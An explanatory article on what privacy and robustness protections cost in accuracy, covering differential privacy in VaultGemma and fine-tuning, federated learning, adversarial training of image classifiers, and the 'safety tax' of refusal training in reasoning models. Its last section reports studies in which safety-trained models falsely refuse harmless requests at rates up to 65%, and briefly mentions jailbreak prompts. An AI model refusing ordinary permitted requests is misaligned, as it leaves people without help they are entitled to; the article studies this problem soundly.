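VaultGemma scored about 20 points lower than Gemma 3 on ARC-E and 28 points lower on TriviaQA, where its score was less than a third of Gemma 3's. The large loss on trivia fits how DP works, because many of the answers appear in only a few places in the training data and DP limits what a model can learn from each. In Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that VaultGemma essentially does not know a fact that appears in a single training sequence, but can learn one that appears in many. They describe it as comparable in usefulness to ordinary models from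 about five years earlier, although it scored nearly nine points below GPT-2 on HellaSwag.

Privacy probably accounts for only part of these gaps. Gemma 3 1B was trained to imitate a larger model, a technique called distillation, and had a newer design and different data. VaultGemma used the data and much of the design of the previous generation, Gemma 2. The token comparison also leaves out the computing that went into that larger model. Isolating the effect of privacy would require a model with VaultGemma's size, data and design but trained without privacy protection, and Google did not report one.

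With this protection, Google found no sign that the model had memorized its training data. Its researchers took about a million samples from the data, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never reproduced them, even approximately, while every ordinary Gemma model they tested sometimes did.

This protection covers sequences of 1,024 tokens rather than people. If one person's details fill three sequences, the guarantee for that person weakens to about ε = 6. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy as a separate record. The guarantee does not cover data added later. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without DP, it reproduced 46% of the items that had appeared 50 times.

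### Fine-tuning on sensitive data

Fine-tuning with differential privacy (DP) protects only the new data, so the model may still leak data it memorized during pretraining. But it can be much more accurate than a model trained with DP from scratch, because it has already learned the language and needs to learn less from the sensitive records.

Two experiments with Llama 3.2 1B show how much the loss of accuracy can vary. In *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (2026), Ullah, Aketi and colleagues fine-tuned the model to sort BBC news articles by topic. Accuracy was 95.2% without privacy, 96.3% at ε = 9 and 94.1% at ε = 2. Noor and colleagues trained the same model on a mixture of tasks, including sorting news by topic, where its accuracy fell from 89.9% to 77.8% at ε = 5, a weaker privacy guarantee than ε = 2.

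The data and tasks differed, but Noor and colleagues' training settings probably explain some of their larger loss. To isolate the effect of privacy, they used the same learning rate and batch size of 64 for private and ordinary training. That is a fair way to study leakage, but the batch size is very small for DP-SGD, and McKenna and colleagues warn that reusing one configuration at every privacy level makes models less accurate than they could be. Tuning also has limits. In Ullah and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell to 67% at ε = 0.7 and varied by several points between runs.

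Private models that score well on such tasks may still make more false statements. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an older six-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 about AI and 231 about science that were written after GPT-J's original training data were collected. They then gave the model each title and asked it to write the article. An automated method called FactScore split the result into claims and measured the percentage that the real article supported.

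| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

On the AI articles, ordinary fine-tuning raised the score by 4.8 points. Most of that gain disappeared at ε = 16, and at ε = 8 the model scored slightly lower than it did without fine-tuning. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the drop at ε = 16 on the AI articles was not statistically significant, but the other three drops were. Human raters checked a sample of 30 AI articles from each of the ordinary and ε = 16 models and found more unsupported claims in the ε = 16 model's articles. This matters because the automated scores often disagreed with the raters about what the source supported.

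Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, did not reveal this problem. The private models often had better perplexity than the ordinary one but still made more false claims. A developer who checked only perplexity could conclude that protecting the training data had not made the model worse.

Ramesh and colleagues also looked for a cause and found that DP spreads a model's predictions over more possible words, which makes wrong answers more likely. In a separate experiment, they taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, over 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it did not learn even the facts that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. They tested only a few facts at each frequency, and a larger dataset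 with bigger batches might give better results. Still, a hospital that fine-tunes a model with DP should not expect it to learn new facts reliably.

### Reducing the extra computing

DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for each example, while ordinary training needs only their average. A gradient has one number for every parameter in the model, so storing thousands of them can take more memory than the model. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured the extra time and memory DP-SGD needs in preference training, which teaches a model to favour the answers people prefer. With a three-billion-parameter model, DP-SGD took six times as long as ordinary training and used over 80 gigabytes of memory on each processor. Large training systems usually split every gradient across many processors, but Jiang and colleagues had to keep complete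 gradients in one place to clip them.

Despite the extra time, the private model ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one only 55% of the time, not far above chance, even at the loose privacy setting of ε = 16. The ordinary model did so 64% of the time.

Clipping a gradient requires only its length, so the computer can save memory by not storing each gradient separately. Existing shortcuts calculate this length directly, but their memory use can grow with the square of the text's length. Ullah and colleagues instead estimate it from 32 random projections, each of which measures how far the gradient extends in a random direction. In their tests on texts of 4,096 tokens, their method reduced peak memory by 15 to 40% per layer and halved the computing for the largest layer.

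A random estimate of a gradient's length will sometimes be too low and let an overlong gradient through. To compensate, Ullah and colleagues add more noise, about 7% more in their experiment at ε = 0.7. At ε = 2 and 9, accuracy was about the same as with exact clipping. The saving comes from better engineering and leaves the privacy guarantee unchanged. It applies mainly to long texts, where the older shortcuts are least efficient.

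Another way is to protect only part of the data. Jiang and colleagues argue that in preference training the prompts and answers are often public or machine-written, and that the sensitive part is which answer a person chose. A choice between answers to a political question, for example, may reveal that person's beliefs. Their method, PrivDPO, hides only the choice. It randomly rescales each example's contribution to training so that the result averages out to the ordinary update, and it needs no separate gradients.

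At ε = 1, PrivDPO ranked the preferred answer first 63.6% of the time with the same three-billion-parameter model, about one percentage point less often than ordinary training. It added negligible time and worked on models of up to 32 billion parameters. Its ε covers only the choice of preferred answer and leaves the text unprotected, so an ε of 1 is not a stronger guarantee than DP-SGD's 16. PrivDPO would be unsuitable if the prompts were patients' questions to a doctor. Where the text is public, protecting it with DP-SGD lowers accuracy for no benefit.

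### Which groups lose the most accuracy?

Clipping and noise can do more harm to small or unusual groups. Suppose a batch contains 95 people from a majority, each with a gradient of 0.2, and five from a minority, each with a gradient of −6 because the model fits their data poorly. The gradients add up to −11, so ordinary training adjusts the parameter in the minority's favour. With a clipping limit of 1, the minority's total shrinks from −30 to −5 while the majority's stays at 19. The sum becomes 14, so the update favours the majority instead. Noise adds to the harm because it can more easily hide a pattern that appears in only five people's data.

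Some of this loss follows from the definition of DP. If one person can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, then k people can change it by a factor of at most e^(kε), again ignoring δ. At ε = 0.01, a group of 20 could raise any probability by no more than 22%, so under any algorithm the model could learn almost nothing specific to them. At ε = 2, this limit is too loose to matter in practice. If the model loses accuracy for a group of 20 at that setting, the cause is the algorithm, the batch size or the amount of data, and engineers may be able to reduce the loss.

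*Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems* compares four recommenders on film ratings and business reviews. With DP-SGD at an ε of about 1, the one based on a neural network lost less than 10% of its ranking quality. Two simpler systems lost more, especially for users with niche tastes. The fourth, which learns to compress and reconstruct each user's history, became much worse for groups with little data. The choice of model therefore affected both the average loss and which users lost most.

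In the same experiments, however, DP-SGD generally narrowed the gap between how often the systems recommended popular and less popular items. Little-known films could be recommended more often while viewers with unusual tastes got worse recommendations. A developer who adds DP should measure accuracy for each group again, because the model may no longer satisfy equal opportunity even if it did before.

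### Federated learning

Federated learning instead protects data by training a model without pooling the data. Suppose ten hospitals want to build a model together. A central server sends each hospital the current version, each hospital trains it on its own patient records, and the server averages the changes and starts another round. The records never leave the hospitals, which may help where law or contracts forbid sharing them.

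This requires extra communication and coordination from the hospitals. A model the size of Gemma 3 1B takes up about two gigabytes. If all ten hospitals download and upload it once in each of 100 rounds, they transfer four terabytes. Every hospital also needs suitable hardware, and the slowest hospital can delay a round. If patients differ greatly between hospitals, the hospitals' changes to the model may conflict, which can slow training or lower accuracy.

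Keeping records at each hospital does not stop the model from memorizing them, and the model changes each hospital sends can also reveal information. Preventing such leaks requires differential privacy, which may need more noise than if the hospitals had pooled their data. If ten hospitals each add noise to a batch a tenth the size of the pooled one, the noise in the final average is about three times as large (the square root of ten). Cryptographic methods that reveal only the total to the server can remove most of this penalty, but they require more computing and communication.

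## Does hardening a model against manipulated inputs cost accuracy?

Some attackers alter the inputs to a trained model, for example by putting stickers on road signs. Even tiny changes can make an ordinary image classifier mislabel almost every picture. The main defence, adversarial training, prevents many of these errors but multiplies the computing needed for training. On the standard image benchmarks, the most robust models are still less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary ones.

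### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small, where the loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. Adversarial training makes the average worst-case loss small:

min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ a change to the image, f_θ(x + δ) the model's answer to the changed image, and L the loss. S is the set of changes the attacker may make. For small images, researchers usually let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108.

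The inner maximization is the attacker's problem and the outer minimization is the developer's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the computer searches for a good attack:

1. Start with a random change within the limit.
2. Calculate which direction of change in each pixel would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel a small step that way, typically by 2.
4. Pull back any pixel that has moved more than 8 from its original value.
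5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the search has taken k steps, then train the model on the resulting image.

Each search step needs a forward pass through the model to get its answer and a backward pass to get the gradient. The training update needs one more of each. With k search steps, an update therefore takes k + 1 pairs of passes instead of one, so a ten-step search makes training take about eleven times as much computation.

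The true figure is slightly lower, because a search step needs gradients only for the image and not for the model's parameters, so it takes less computing than a full training step. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) counted the operations in a common ten-step method and found that an update took as much computing as 27 forward passes, nine times the three needed for ordinary training.

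Developers can save computing by using fewer search steps. *Generalist++* (2025) used three steps instead of ten on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. By the k + 1 rule, this takes about 36% of the computing. Training with a single step takes even less, but Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues note in *MeanSparse* (2024) that the resulting models do not hold up well against more complex attacks. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), the largest model correctly classified 43.8% of attacked images after one-step training and 47.6% after two-step training. The one-step version had scored higher than a smaller model on a weaker test, so its weakness was easy to miss.

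### The argument that robustness must lower accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a simple task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust. Each input belongs to class +1 or class −1 and has one reliable feature, which equals the correct class 95% of the time. It also has many other features, each almost useless alone because its values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred only slightly above zero for class +1 and slightly below zero for class −1.

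Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each centred on 0.03 or −0.03 depending on the class. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right class more than 99% of the time. An ordinary model will rely on that average because it predicts the class more accurately than the reliable feature does.

An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move the average from 0.03 to −0.03. A model that uses the average is then wrong more than 99% of the time. The same shift barely affects the reliable feature, whose value is 1 or −1. A model that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. Without an attack, this robust model is more than four percentage points less accurate than the one that uses the average.

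Combining the features more cleverly does not avoid the problem. A model that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be wrong in only 1% of cases. The reliable feature is wrong in 5%, so when it disagrees with the weak features, the model must follow the weak features at least four times out of five. The attacker creates the same disagreement in the other 95% of cases. The model then gets at most a fifth of those right, so its accuracy under attack is at most 19%. More data would not help, because the conflict comes from the task itself.

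However, Tsipras and colleagues found that with few training examples, adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy, especially on handwritten digits, because it taught the model to ignore irrelevant variation. As they added examples, the benefit shrank and then became a loss.

### Are real images like this?

The argument holds only if classes overlap, or nearly do, once the attacker has changed the inputs. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real images meet that condition. In CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, they found the two most similar training images from different classes. Turning one into the other would require changing at least one pixel value by about 54. An attacker who can change each value by at most 8 cannot make the two images identical, even by altering both.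 Three other datasets were also separated enough, although in two of them the researchers had to exclude a few duplicate or very noisy images.

When classes are this far apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest member is both perfectly accurate and robust, because no permitted change can bring an image closer to the wrong class. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in image classification.

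Their proof assumes access to every possible member of each class, but a real developer has only a sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that, although human vision suggests that accurate and robust classifiers exist and ordinary training finds accurate ones, the available data may not be enough to learn one that is both.

Yang and colleagues' experiments point to the same difficulty. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of its training images, and about 93% of them under attack. On new images, the figures fell to 83.5% and 43.5%. The network was large enough to be both accurate and robust on images it had seen, but this did not carry over to new ones. An ordinary network classified 93.8% of new images correctly, but none under attack, so at this early stage robustness lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about ten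 percentage points.

Better training recovered part of the lost accuracy. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to a robust training method. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% on ordinary images and from 54.4% to 62.4% on attacked ones. Because both figures rose, the original design was well inside the Pareto frontier. For images like these, the gap seems to come more from limits in data and training methods than from an unavoidable trade-off. The argument of Tsipras and colleagues is stronger where classes overlap, as neighbouring grades of a disease may.

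### The best results so far

Claims about robustness need independent tests, because a defence can defeat a weak attack without being robust. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that attacks adapted to one defence cut its accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 62% to 11%. Tests can also contain errors, and a bug in an earlier version of this one made the changes to the images ten times larger than the defence allowed.

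RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reduces the problem by running the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack, on every model. The leaderboard assumes the attacker knows everything about the model. The best accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images rose from 44% for an early adversarially trained model to 71% in 2023. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% in 2024, and Amini and colleagues then raised that to 75.3%.

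*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the accuracy of 186 robust models with that of ordinary models, a comparison missing from RobustBench. The table shows the most robust model on each dataset. On ImageNet, the attacker can change each pixel value by only 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Dataset | Robust model, ordinary images | Robust model, attacked images | Best ordinary model, ordinary images |
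|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The gaps on ordinary images are about 6, 21 and 12 percentage points. They reflect both adversarial training and differences in architecture, since the best ordinary models are built differently. Where Bunzel found a published score for an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture, the average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Including weak models from 2019 and 2020 makes these losses look larger than they would be with current methods, but the ordinary ImageNet models were trained with an older recipe, which makes the ImageNet loss look smaller.

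On ImageNet, the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models has narrowed. The robust models published in 2019 averaged 62.6% on ordinary images, 25 percentage points below the best ordinary model of the time. Those from 2024 averaged 77.4%, about 14 points below. Bunzel's comparison includes no models after 2024, so the gap may have narrowed further since.

The CIFAR-10 record took a great deal of data and computing for such a small task. Bartoldson and colleagues added 300 million generated images to the original training set of 50,000 and used over 10²¹ FLOPs for training. They also found that earlier work had wasted computing. A model less than a third the size of the previous record holder, trained on more images with the same total computing, was about one percentage point more accurate under attack. Size matters when a model has to run on a camera's own chip, and Bartoldson and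 colleagues estimate that halving a model from its most efficient size adds only about 10% to the training compute.

Amini and colleagues improved a model's resistance to manipulated inputs without retraining it. Their method, MeanSparse, inserts a filter that replaces internal signals close to their average with the average itself, which removes variation that an attacker could exploit. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. But the filter also blocks some of the gradients that many attacks follow, so an attack designed for it might undo part of the improvement.

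### Energy, and the limits of more computing

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 models on CIFAR-10 for *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. They estimated energy use by repeatedly sampling the power drawn by the processors and adding an allowance for cooling and other overheads. Estimated carbon emissions grew with compute to the power 0.95, while the best accuracy under attack grew with compute to the power 0.01. At those rates, ten times as much computing would produce about nine times the emissions but raise accuracy under attack from 60% to only about 61.4%.

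That slope applies to the settings they tried, with at most a million generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues did better by using far more images and choosing model sizes more carefully, but they predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. They also predict that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced processors.

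Part of the remaining shortfall comes from invalid test images. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong to be invalid, because the attack had made the object unrecognizable or turned it into something else. Without those images, the model's score rises from 73.7% to 79.5%. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 made the judgments, so the exact number is uncertain.

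Some published carbon figures are much less reliable. *Towards Sustainable SecureML* (Hasan, Shahid and Imteaj, 2024) reports that emissions rise with the strength of the attack, even for a model with no defence. Making this kind of attack stronger should not make it take longer to compute. Yet the recorded times for the undefended model grow by about 16.5 seconds with each increase in attack strength, as they would if nobody had reset the timer between tests.

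### When is the protection worth its price?

Bunzel suggests that a business might accept a two-point loss of accuracy as insurance against attacks, while a ten-point loss could make a model unusable. As with the road signs, whether a loss is acceptable also depends on how often attackers tamper with inputs and how much harm follows.

If the models in a roadside camera that anyone can approach performed as they do on CIFAR-10, the ordinary model would get 99.5% of untouched images right and, in the worst case, no tampered ones. The hardened model would get 93.6% of untouched images right and, in the worst case, 75.3% of tampered ones. If all errors did equal harm, hardening would reduce total harm once vandals had tampered with more than about 7% of images. If errors on tampered images did a hundred times as much harm as other errors, that threshold would fall to about one image in 1,300.

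If a factory photographs bottles on its own enclosed production line, an attacker would have to break into its network to alter the images, and could then probably change the inspection results directly. Hardening the model would add errors every day and prevent almost none, so the factory should spend the money on securing the network. The same reasoning applies to a robot in a closed warehouse. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), ordinary training produced the most accurate models, which beat the best adversarially trained ones by more than the variation between repeated runs.

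Keeping a model secret protects it less than keeping attackers away from its inputs. Tsipras and colleagues explain that models trained separately on the same task tend to rely on the same fragile features, so an attacker can develop an attack on one model and use it on another.

The road authority would also have to check that the model was protected against the right kind of attack. The benchmark attacks change every pixel slightly, whereas a sticker changes a few pixels a lot. Neither resembles the reworded requests that people use to get past a chatbot's safeguards. A model that scores 75% on RobustBench could do much worse on signs with stickers. The authority should therefore include stickers in the set S during training, and then measure accuracy on photographs of real signs that testers have defaced.

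## Does safety training make language models less capable?

Safety training can make a language model less capable. In published experiments, losses have ranged from nothing measurable to two thirds of a model's score on reasoning tests. Most of that variation comes from the choice of training examples and method.

### Why learning to refuse can disturb other skills

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict a huge collection of text. Developers then fine-tune it to behave well. The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on dangerous requests paired with refusals, and each update changes the model's parameters to make the refusal more likely. Preference training adjusts the same parameters. Because these parameters also help the model do algebra or recall facts, an update that improves refusals can make the model worse at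 other tasks.

Imagine a model with only two parameters. The safety examples call for adjusting them in the direction (3, 4), while a set of maths examples calls for (−2, 0). If the developer takes a small step of size η in the safety direction,

change in maths error ≈ −η × (3 × −2 + 4 × 0) = +6η.

The maths error rises because the two sets of examples pull the first parameter in opposite directions. If the maths examples had required (2, 0), the same step would have improved maths as well. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this interference as one of several causes of lost capability, along with poor data and badly calibrated refusals.

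Researchers calculate the resulting loss, the safety tax, as follows:

safety tax = capability score before safety training − capability score after it.

A negative value means the model improved. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues, which called it the alignment tax. In 2022, OpenAI tried to limit such losses in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by mixing pretraining-style text into its preference training. Mixing in general data is still a common remedy, but it takes more computing.

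### The Safety Tax experiment

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured how much capability safety training removes from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Their main model was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had trained from Alibaba's Qwen-32B-instruct on worked solutions. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it in five passes over 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. They tested two versions of the data: reasoned refusals, with a long chain of thought about why the request was harmful, and direct refusals, in which the whole chain of thought was "I should not answer this question!"

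The accuracy tests covered competition maths (AIME24 and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA). For the harm test, an automated judge counted the harmful answers to 1,000 new harmful questions. All figures are percentages.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
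| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| With reasoned refusals | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |
| With direct refusals | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |

Reasoned refusals lowered average accuracy by 7.1 percentage points and harmful answers by 29.6, so the model lost about 0.24 points of accuracy for each point by which harmful answers fell. With direct refusals, it lost about 0.52 overall. Going from reasoned to direct refusals reduced harmful answers by another 30 points, but the model lost more accuracy for each of these additional points, about 0.79.

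Training on direct refusals left the model less accurate than Qwen had been before it learned to reason. The 1,000 examples, each with a one-line chain of thought, probably also taught the model to stop reasoning through maths problems. An experiment in *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) supports this. It forced a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model to skip its chain of thought, with no extra training, and the share of harmful requests the model answered safely rose from 36% to nearly 100%. A shorter chain of thought therefore makes a model safer, but a reasoning model needs a long one to solve hard problems.

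The averages give each benchmark equal weight, so AIME24, with only 30 questions, counts as much as MATH500, with 500. The drop from 40% to 30% on AIME24 is a difference of three questions. If every question counted equally, the loss would be 5.2 points for reasoned refusals and 36.8 for direct ones. The harm score gives every question equal weight, including one that asks for a Spanish swear word, which Huang and colleagues treat as harmful.

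The downside of this safety measure was almost entirely lost capability, because the extra computing was trivial. On eight high-end processors, training took 10 minutes with direct refusals and just under 15 with reasoned ones.

Training on reasoned refusals had very different effects on two other reasoning models built from Qwen. A model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lost only one point on GPQA, while its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. A model called LIMO lost eight points, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Because LIMO became worse on both measures, its result shows a failure of the method rather than a trade-off between accuracy and safety.

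### Why another study found little loss

The reasoned refusals came from SafeChain, a dataset that Jiang and colleagues had built to make reasoning models safer without making them less capable, and they reported that it did. After training on all 40,000 examples, their seven-billion-parameter model scored almost the same as before on MATH-500 (83.4% before, 83.6% after) and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test (39.3% before, 39.6% after). It answered two fewer questions correctly on AIME24 and improved on two simpler programming tests.

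The two studies used the data differently. Over half of the requests in the full dataset are benign, but Huang and colleagues selected only harmful ones. The answers also came from a DeepSeek model closely related to the models Jiang and colleagues trained. Huang and colleagues suggest that this match explains why their DeepSeek model lost so little.

A comparison in the SafeChain study suggests that the form of the answers affects capability more than the share of benign requests does. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an older chatbot model that does not write long chains of thought, answer the same 40,000 requests, including the benign ones. Training on those answers lowered the LiveCodeBench score from 39.3% to 14.5%.

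But the GPT-3.5 answers also made the model much safer. They raised its share of safe responses on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, from 36% to 95%, while SafeChain raised it to only 53%. Jiang and colleagues therefore preserved the model's abilities partly by accepting a smaller improvement in safety. Their result shows that some safety training causes almost no loss of ability, but it doesn't show that a model can become very safe without such a loss.

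### Rewriting the examples in the model's own words

If mismatched answers cause much of the loss, a developer can reduce it by making the safety examples sound more like the model. Xie and colleagues asked a model to rewrite each refusal and its chain of thought in its own words. When a rewrite was too long or commented on the task, they used the original instead. They then fine-tuned the model on the resulting examples.

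Ordinary fine-tuning on the direct refusals from the Safety Tax experiment cut the average reasoning score of s1.1-7B, a smaller version of s1.1-32B, from 57.8% to 18.5%. With rewritten refusals, the score fell only to 48.7%. The model's average safety score on three tests was 38.3% before any safety training, 99.5% after training on the original refusals and 96.3% after training on the rewritten ones. On the 32-billion-parameter model, rewriting the refusals reduced the loss in reasoning score from 21.4 points to 8.3, but the share of safe responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) fell from 91.6% to 82.0%.

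Xie and colleagues also trained models on 600 examples, varying how many were rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten. They attribute the improvement to the closer match between the examples and the model's usual way of writing. Rewriting may also help by replacing one repeated sentence with more varied reasoning, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

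Xie and colleagues improved safety without lowering the reasoning score in one configuration, where they trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, at a fifth of the usual learning rate. With rewritten refusals, safety rose from 38.3% to 98.7% and the reasoning score rose slightly, from 57.8% to 59.2%. The same training on the original refusals left all three safety scores unchanged. The result is promising, but it comes from one small model and one dataset.

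### Removing the conflicting part of an update

Another remedy, gradient projection, changes the update instead of the data. In the two-parameter example, the safety step of (3, 4) harmed maths only through its first number. Gradient projection sets that number to zero, and the resulting step of (0, 4) does not affect maths, to a first approximation. The safety error falls by 16η instead of 25η, so protecting maths slows the safety learning.

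The version by Sun, Zhang and colleagues protects helpfulness and truthfulness. Every few training steps, they use up to 200 examples per skill to calculate which directions matter for each, then remove those directions from the safety updates. They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with supervised fine-tuning.

| Test | Before safety training | Ordinary training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
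| StrongREJECT (safety) | 44.83 | 90.48 | 87.37 |
| WildChat (safety) | 16.00 | 64.20 | 57.60 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.33 | 57.30 | 63.03 |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 3.33 | 0.79 | 3.61 |
| AdvGLUE (misleading inputs) | 77.55 | 69.48 | 69.72 |

Projection recovered most of the lost ability to follow instructions and all of the small loss on factual questions. It recovered almost none of the loss on misleading inputs, which the protected skills did not cover. The model also became a little less safe than with ordinary training. Training with projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary training and 4 hours 5 minutes for training with general data mixed in.

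The study's headline figure exaggerates the benefit of projection. The figure is an average of percentage changes across ten tests, and projection raises it from 33.9 to 39.1. That increase comes entirely from SimpleQA, where the share of correct answers rose from 0.79% to 3.61%. The average across the other nine tests fell, so the scores on individual tests are a better guide.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

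Huang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning and warn that their result may not hold for reinforcement learning, which leading developers also use. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The training text therefore already matches how the model writes.

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined this method with gradient projection and trained on safety, maths and programming problems together. A program can check a maths answer or run the code, but another language model grades the safety responses, which makes those rewards less objective. The grading criteria are an explicit assessment of the request, harmless content, consistency between the reasoning and the answer, and useful advice alongside a refusal.

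The table shows results for three DeepSeek models. WildJailbreak is a set of jailbreak prompts, and capability is the average score on five tests of maths, programming and knowledge.

| Model size | Safe on WildJailbreak, before | After | Capability, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.0% | 98.0% | 45.9% | 47.4% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 98.4% | 65.5% | 64.8% |
| 14 billion | 56.0% | 100.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% |

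Safety improved greatly, and average capability barely changed. The paper's claim that the method effectively eliminates the tax is still slightly too strong, because the seven-billion-parameter model lost six points on LiveCodeBench. Projection explains only part of the good results. Without it, the same model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 1.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench.

Sun, Liu and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, on 1,024 processors. On a test of both answers and reasoning, safe answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and the score for safe reasoning rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. A change this small is hard to interpret because, as Ulurmak and Kurban note, the wording of prompts and minor changes in procedure can matter as much as the gap between two strong models.

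This is the closest of these experiments to the scale of leading commercial systems, and it suggests that severe losses are not inevitable in large models. Most of the other evidence comes from open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a few minutes or hours of safety training. Leading developers train much larger models for longer, on many kinds of data mixed together, so the percentages from small models poorly predict how much capability their safety training removes. Small experiments are more useful for identifying which methods reduce capability more than necessary.

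Developers aim to improve safety and usefulness together. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 describes a late training stage intended to make the model more helpful and harmless while refining its reasoning. Even so, Jiang and colleagues found that R1 responded safely to 85% of the requests in StrongREJECT but only 63% of those in WildJailbreak.

### False refusals learned in training

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests, and capability tests can miss this important loss because maths questions rarely look dangerous. A model may keep all its skill at maths and still refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. Benchmarks for false refusals, of which XSTest is one of the most widely used, consist of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and measure the share that the model refuses.

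Models can learn to refuse harmful requests from very few examples, but they may also start refusing harmless ones. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-7B on ten direct refusals, its average safety rose from 38% to 89%, but its refusal rate on harmless XSTest requests also rose, from 0% to 48%. With 1,000 examples, it refused 50% of the harmless requests.

Another dataset, R1-ACT, includes examples in which the model considers a request, decides it is harmless and answers it. Training on all 959 examples led to false refusals on 19% of the XSTest requests. When Xie and colleagues used only ten of the examples, all with harmful requests, the rate was 56%. Safety training needs to include harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

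Sun, Liu and colleagues tested this by adding harmless requests to their own safety training. The table compares their results with those of other safety methods for reasoning models. The false-refusal rate is an average across three benchmarks.

| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original DeepSeek model (7 billion) | 52% | 5% |
| SafeChain | 59% | 2% |
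| STAR-1 | 94% | 35% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 97% | 65% |
| SAVeR² without harmless requests | 99% | 48% |
| SAVeR² with harmless requests | 96% | 22% |

Adding harmless requests to the training data more than halved false refusals and lowered safety by three points. These requests came from the same collection as one of the three benchmarks, which could make the improvement look larger than it is, but false refusals also fell on the other two, from 42% to 10% and from 36% to 18%. Other methods in the table beat STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 on both measures, so neither is on the Pareto frontier.

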